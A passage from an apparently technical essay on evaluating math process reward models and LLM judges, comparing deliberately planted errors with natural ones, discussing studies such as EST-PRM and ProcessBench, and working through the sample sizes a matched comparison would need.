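The mismatch is smaller for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Extra training on planning data raised its PRMScore on PRMBench by 2.0 points but its ProcessBench F1 by only 0.1. Judging that training by PRMBench alone would have overstated its benefit on ProcessBench.

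A failure to improve would be just as hard to interpret, since stilted wording or too little data could make the training ineffective even if the errors were realistic. A fairer experiment would train two copies of one model on solutions to the same problems, one set with planted errors and the other with natural errors, and with equally reliable labels for both. PRM800K could supply both sets, because it has correct solutions in which errors could be planted and flawed solutions with human labels. Neither of the 2026 studies made this comparison.

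## What can planted errors measure that natural errors cannot?

Planted errors can be useful even if they don't resemble natural ones, because the tester can change one thing in a solution and keep the rest fixed. A solution with a natural error usually differs from a correct one in method, wording and length too, and any of these could affect a verifier's verdict.

### The same solution with and without the error

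Mittal and Arike gave each judge an altered step and, in a separate run, the original step with the same text before it.

| Judge | Flags the altered step | Flags the original step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 65.1 |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 81.6 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 ranks first at rejecting altered steps, but it also rejects nearly three in ten of the originals and ranks last on the difference between the two rates. ProcessBench can also expose an over-strict verifier because it includes correct solutions, but these are not corrected versions of its flawed ones.

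Pairing also makes a test more sensitive. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing two models question by question instead of by their averages. Hard questions lower both scores, so much of their effect cancels out. The same reasoning applies to two versions of one solution.

Planted errors can also separate faults that usually occur together. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), three judges read the same 720 solutions in five versions, with errors planted separately in the reasoning and in the final answer. In one version, a wrong answer replaces the right one everywhere in the reasoning, so the solution stays consistent. If a judge accepts this version more readily, it is rewarding consistency rather than correctness.

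A solution with a natural error can also be paired with a correct version if someone repairs it. The repaired cosine solution, for example, keeps the first two steps of the flawed one. An expert who has just located an error could often write the repair, although a flawed olympiad proof may need a new argument.

A harder objection is that even a clean paired test measures the wrong thing if real errors are harder for verifiers to catch. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) gives an example from outside mathematics, a scoring system that decides whether to withhold a model's answer to a database question. Its judge-based checks withheld 70% to 90% of planted errors, but the system withheld only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers. It also withheld over a third of the unaltered controls, so part of its success on planted errors came from withholding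 many answers regardless of whether they had been altered. All the planted errors came from the system's own checklist, which real errors may not match.

### Choosing the type and position

A tester can plant the same number of errors of each type, even if models make some types more often than others. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) spreads 12 errors over three copies of each research paper, so that every combination of four error types and three levels of severity appears once. With natural errors, a tester would have to search many papers to find all 12 combinations.

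This kind of control can reveal where a verifier is weak. In Mittal and Arike's tests, o4-mini caught 94.9% of edits that swapped an operator but only 81.1% of moderate rewrites, a sample of just 37. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini caught more errors near the end of a solution, while DeepSeek-V3.1 did about equally well throughout. When they had to locate the error in a whole solution, all three models tended to name a step that was too early.

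Results from planted errors apply only to the types of error that the tester thought of, and a language model may produce a narrow range even within those types. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) compared model-written student errors with real ones. Annotators mistook 83.7% of the model-written programs for human work and rated the errors in them as more plausible than the real ones. But two kinds of logical fault made up 68% of the model's errors, while 28% of the real programs had errors that fitted none of the named categories.

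Planting is most valuable for errors that are rare in natural solutions. Gull and colleagues planted misstated rules because their labelled solutions contained almost none behind correct answers. But when errors are rare, false alarms become a bigger problem, and a test with plenty of errors can hide this. If a share $\pi$ of solutions is flawed, and a verifier flags a share $d$ of the flawed ones and a share $f$ of the correct ones, then

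$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1 - \pi) f}.$$

In *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test on medical physics calculations, five recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, caught at least 96.7% of the planted errors with at most 4% false alarms. If 1% of calculations were wrong, only about 20% of the alarms from a model with exactly those rates would be real. For the other seven models, at most 9% of alarms would be real when they checked only the result. ProcessBench also can't show what share of alarms would be real in ordinary use, because Zheng and colleagues deliberately balanced right and wrong answers.

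The high catch rates also make it hard to rank the five best models. To separate them, a tester has to plant harder errors, and it isn't obvious how to do that without knowing which errors the models miss in practice.

### New items and labels

Public test items can leak into training data and may then need replacing. A tester who has a correct solution can plant a new error with one request to a language model, whereas labelling a natural error can take hours of expert time.

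But a new error in an old solution isn't an entirely new item, because a verifier trained on the original could detect the change without checking the mathematics. A fresh test needs new correct solutions, which someone has to check. This is still easier than locating errors, since the experts in ProcessBench agreed much more readily on correct solutions than on flawed ones. The expert-approved templates of Gull and colleagues avoid most of this work, but their solutions aren't written by a model. New items also don't prevent developers from training on errors made by the same recipe, as happened with FG-PRM.

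Planting an error also provides a label in cases where readers might disagree, as they did about the solutions that ProcessBench discarded. A tester who deletes a step from a complete argument knows exactly what is missing, even if readers would argue about whether the gap matters.

To test whether judges notice missing reasoning, Mittal and Arike removed between 10% and 70% of the steps in the middle region of each solution and asked the judges to rate completeness from 0 to 4. The average ratings ranged from 3.75 to 3.90 with 10% removed, and were still between 2.91 and 3.29 with 70% removed. Natural solutions can't provide a test like this, because nobody knows what share of the intended reasoning a model left out.

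The correct ratings are less clear. The reference ratings came from GPT-4.1, which saw the deleted steps and gave an average of 2.17 at the highest level of deletion. A competent reader can fill in some missing algebra, so a fairly high rating isn't always a mistake. The tester knows where the gap is because they removed the steps, but people still have to decide whether it is an error.

### EST-PRM

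*EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether PRM scores stay the same when a solution is edited without changing its correctness. The test used 400 problems from GSM8K, 400 from MATH-500 (a subset of MATH) and 200 from PRMBench. Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote five solutions to each problem, and 4,687 of the 5,000 solutions remained after filtering.

They then prompted the same model to corrupt half of the solutions by adding a subtle logical error, an arithmetic mistake or a sign flip to one step near the middle. They told it to make the later steps follow from the change and to keep the original style. In a manual review of 200 corrupted solutions, 98% kept the original style and formatting.

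The main test applies three further changes to both correct and flawed solutions, none of which should affect whether the final answer is right:

- Adding restatements, such as "Let me restate what we have so far", followed by a paraphrase.
- Reordering steps that don't depend on one another.
- Adding phrases that express confidence, such as "Clearly" or "By definition".

Three annotators checked 500 of the changed solutions and judged the reasoning intact in 96.4% of those with restatements, 88.7% of those with reordered steps and 98.9% of those with confident phrases. Shihab and colleagues removed the solutions the annotators found invalid, but roughly one in nine of the unchecked solutions with reordered steps may also be invalid.

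They measured how strongly each PRM's score correlates with whether the final answer is correct. A correlation of 1 means perfect separation, and 0 means none. The last three columns come from subtracting the published drops.

| Verifier | Original | Restatements added | Steps reordered | Confident phrases added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
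| Skywork PRM | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek PRM | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| RLHFlow PRM | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3-8B critic | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Reordering hurt Math-Shepherd and Skywork most, while restatements hurt the Qwen and DeepSeek PRMs most. RLHFlow's correlation was already low, so it could not fall much. The critic barely changed, although it started below most of the PRMs. Adding restatements also raised the Qwen PRM's score by more than 10% in 47.6% of solutions.

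Much of the effect of restatements could come from how Shihab and colleagues scored the solutions. They averaged the step scores for every PRM. If a solution has $k$ steps with average score $\bar r$, and someone inserts $m$ steps with average score $\bar r_{\text{new}}$, the solution's score changes by

$$\frac{m}{k + m}\left(\bar r_{\text{new}} - \bar r\right).$$

Suppose a PRM scores four steps at 0.9 each and the wrong step at 0.1, for an average of 0.74. Adding three restatements that score 0.95 each raises the average to about 0.82, though the wrong step still scores 0.1. On ProcessBench, the PRM would still find the error with a threshold of 0.5.

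*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) used the lowest step score for a Qwen PRM and the last step score for a Skywork PRM, to match how each was trained. It found that rewording, changing verbosity and reordering within a step barely changed either model's scores. Those edits are milder than EST-PRM's, so the two results don't contradict each other. The paper edited solutions from ProcessBench, which shows that this kind of test works just as well with edits to natural solutions and doesn't need planted errors.

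PRMBench labels needless repetition as wrong, while EST-PRM treats it as a harmless change that a PRM should ignore. A PRM can't satisfy both tests, so a developer has to decide first whether the score should measure correctness alone or both correctness and conciseness.

The correctness labels in EST-PRM come from final answers, so a solution that reaches the right answer through a wrong step is labeled correct. The uncorrupted half may contain Llama-3-70B's own wrong answers. If so, the dataset has planted and natural errors from the same generator on the same problems, but Shihab and colleagues don't report separate scores for the two.

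### Does a human style check rule out hidden cues?

The review of 200 solutions is good evidence that few of EST-PRM's corruptions look odd to a person. Allowing for sampling error, probably between 95% and 99% of the corruptions kept the original style. The review is much weaker evidence that a model can't distinguish the edited solutions from the unedited ones.

People and programs notice different things in text. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito and Callison-Burch, 2019) found that methods for generating more convincing text also introduced statistical oddities that made the text easy for automatic systems to detect. The language models of 2019 were far weaker than current ones, but a verifier is a language model too and may respond to patterns that no reader sees. EST-PRM reduces this risk by having the same model write and corrupt the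 solutions. But these are different tasks, and corrupting a solution on request may leave traces that solving a problem does not.

*Beyond Imitation* (2026), a study of automated peer review, asked people whether 50 planted contradictions read naturally. All the review systems it tested did worse on real mistakes than on the planted ones. Unnatural wording in the planted ones is one possible reason, but the real mistakes may simply have been harder.

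A more direct check would be a sham edit, in which the model that planted the error rewrites the same step with nearly the same prompt, but is told to keep the step correct. For the cosine solution, a sham edit of step 1 might read "taking 360 from 568 leaves 208", and the planted version "taking 360 from 568 leaves 218". Suppose a verifier flags 5% of original steps, 15% of sham edits and 80% of planted errors (invented numbers). Then, of the 75-point rise from original steps to planted errors, 10 points come from the editing and 65 from the error.

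*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar control in another field, a comparison whose true effect is known to be zero. The rewordings by Tiwari and colleagues are close to sham edits, and their small effect suggests that GPT-4o's phrasing alone doesn't much disturb those two PRMs. Sham edits can't detect every cue, because a model may write differently when it has to make a mistake, and that difference would appear only in the planted versions.

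### A matched comparison

No study seems to have compared planted and natural errors in mathematics with all the main differences removed. Wu and colleagues came close when they sampled planted errors at the exact points where a model had gone wrong, but they did this to check their injector, not to score a verifier. The design proposed below combines fixes for the weaknesses of existing studies.

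It starts from natural errors with human labels, and plants a counterpart for each one:

| What to match | How | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Plant the error in a correct solution to the same problem | One set has harder problems |
| Generator | Use a correct solution by the same model | One set has subtler errors or a different style |
| Type | Plant an error of the same type | One set has more calculation slips |
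| Position | Plant it at the same step, in a solution of similar length | Late errors give more chances for false alarms |
| Later steps | Let the generator continue from the false step | Contradictions give the planted error away |
| Labels | Have the same experts label both sets without knowing the source | One set keeps ambiguous cases that the other discards |

The verifier should then do the same task on both sets, with the same prompt or threshold. Naming the first wrong step is a good choice because both PRMs and critics can do it, and a tester can derive the answer from existing verdicts on every step, as Pandit and colleagues did.

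The tester should report the catch rate and the acceptance rate separately for natural and planted errors. The acceptance rate comes from untouched correct solutions for natural errors, and from sham edits (edits that leave a correct solution correct) for planted ones. A single F1 score could hide the fact that a verifier catches more planted errors only because edited text makes it stricter.

Matching planted errors to natural ones leaves out the problems that a generator always gets wrong, because the tester needs a correct solution from that generator. Close matching can also remove the difference under study. If natural errors are hard to find because they occur where models are weak, errors planted in the same places will be hard to find too.

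It would therefore help to score ordinary planted errors too, and weight each type's catch rate by how common that type is among the natural errors. The difference between the weighted and raw rates shows how much the mix of types matters. Any remaining gap between the weighted rate and the catch rate on natural errors comes from position, context, wording or something else.

### How many solutions would it take?

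Suppose a verifier catches 80% of planted errors and 70% of natural ones. The usual approximation for the number of flawed solutions needed of each kind, which the software library *evalci* (2026) also uses, is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\left[p_1(1 - p_1) + p_2(1 - p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.16 + 0.21)}{0.01} \approx 290.$$

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. Detecting a gap between 80% and 75% would take about 1,090 errors of each kind.

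Planted errors are not the bottleneck. C2-Faith has 450 and PRMBench about 6,000. Natural errors are scarcer:

| Source of natural errors | Flawed solutions |
|---|---|
| ProcessBench, GSM8K | 207 |
| ProcessBench, MATH | 594 |
| ProcessBench, OlympiadBench | 661 |
| ProcessBench, Omni-MATH | 759 |
| Largest group from one generator within one part of ProcessBench | 131 |
| Hard2Verify | 158 |

Three parts of ProcessBench are large enough, but only if the tester mixes generators. With 131 errors of each kind, the smallest gap that the test could reliably detect below 80% would be about 15 points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is the only generator with more than 290 flawed solutions in the whole benchmark. It has 371, on problems ranging from grade-school to olympiad level.

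Planted errors are easy to make, so extra ones can partly make up for a shortage of natural errors. About 220 natural errors and 500 planted ones would give the same power as 290 of each. Pairing planted and natural errors by problem also helps. If the verifier catches only the planted error in 20% of pairs and only the natural one in 10%, about 230 pairs are enough. But five altered versions of one solution are not five independent tests, and neither are five runs of a verifier on the same solution. *evalci* accounts for this dependence by resampling whole groups of related items.

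Comparing one verifier's average scores on planted and natural errors doesn't show whether the planted test identifies the best verifier. If every verifier scores 10 points lower on natural errors, the ranking stays the same and a developer can still choose by the planted test. If only some verifiers score lower, the developer may choose the wrong one. The comparison therefore needs several verifiers from different families.

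Showing a change in ranking takes more data than showing a gap in averages. To detect a 10-point drop in one verifier's lead over another, a tester would need roughly 580 errors of each kind if the two verifiers' misses are unrelated, and fewer if they tend to miss the same errors. The MATH part of ProcessBench has 594 errors, which is just enough.
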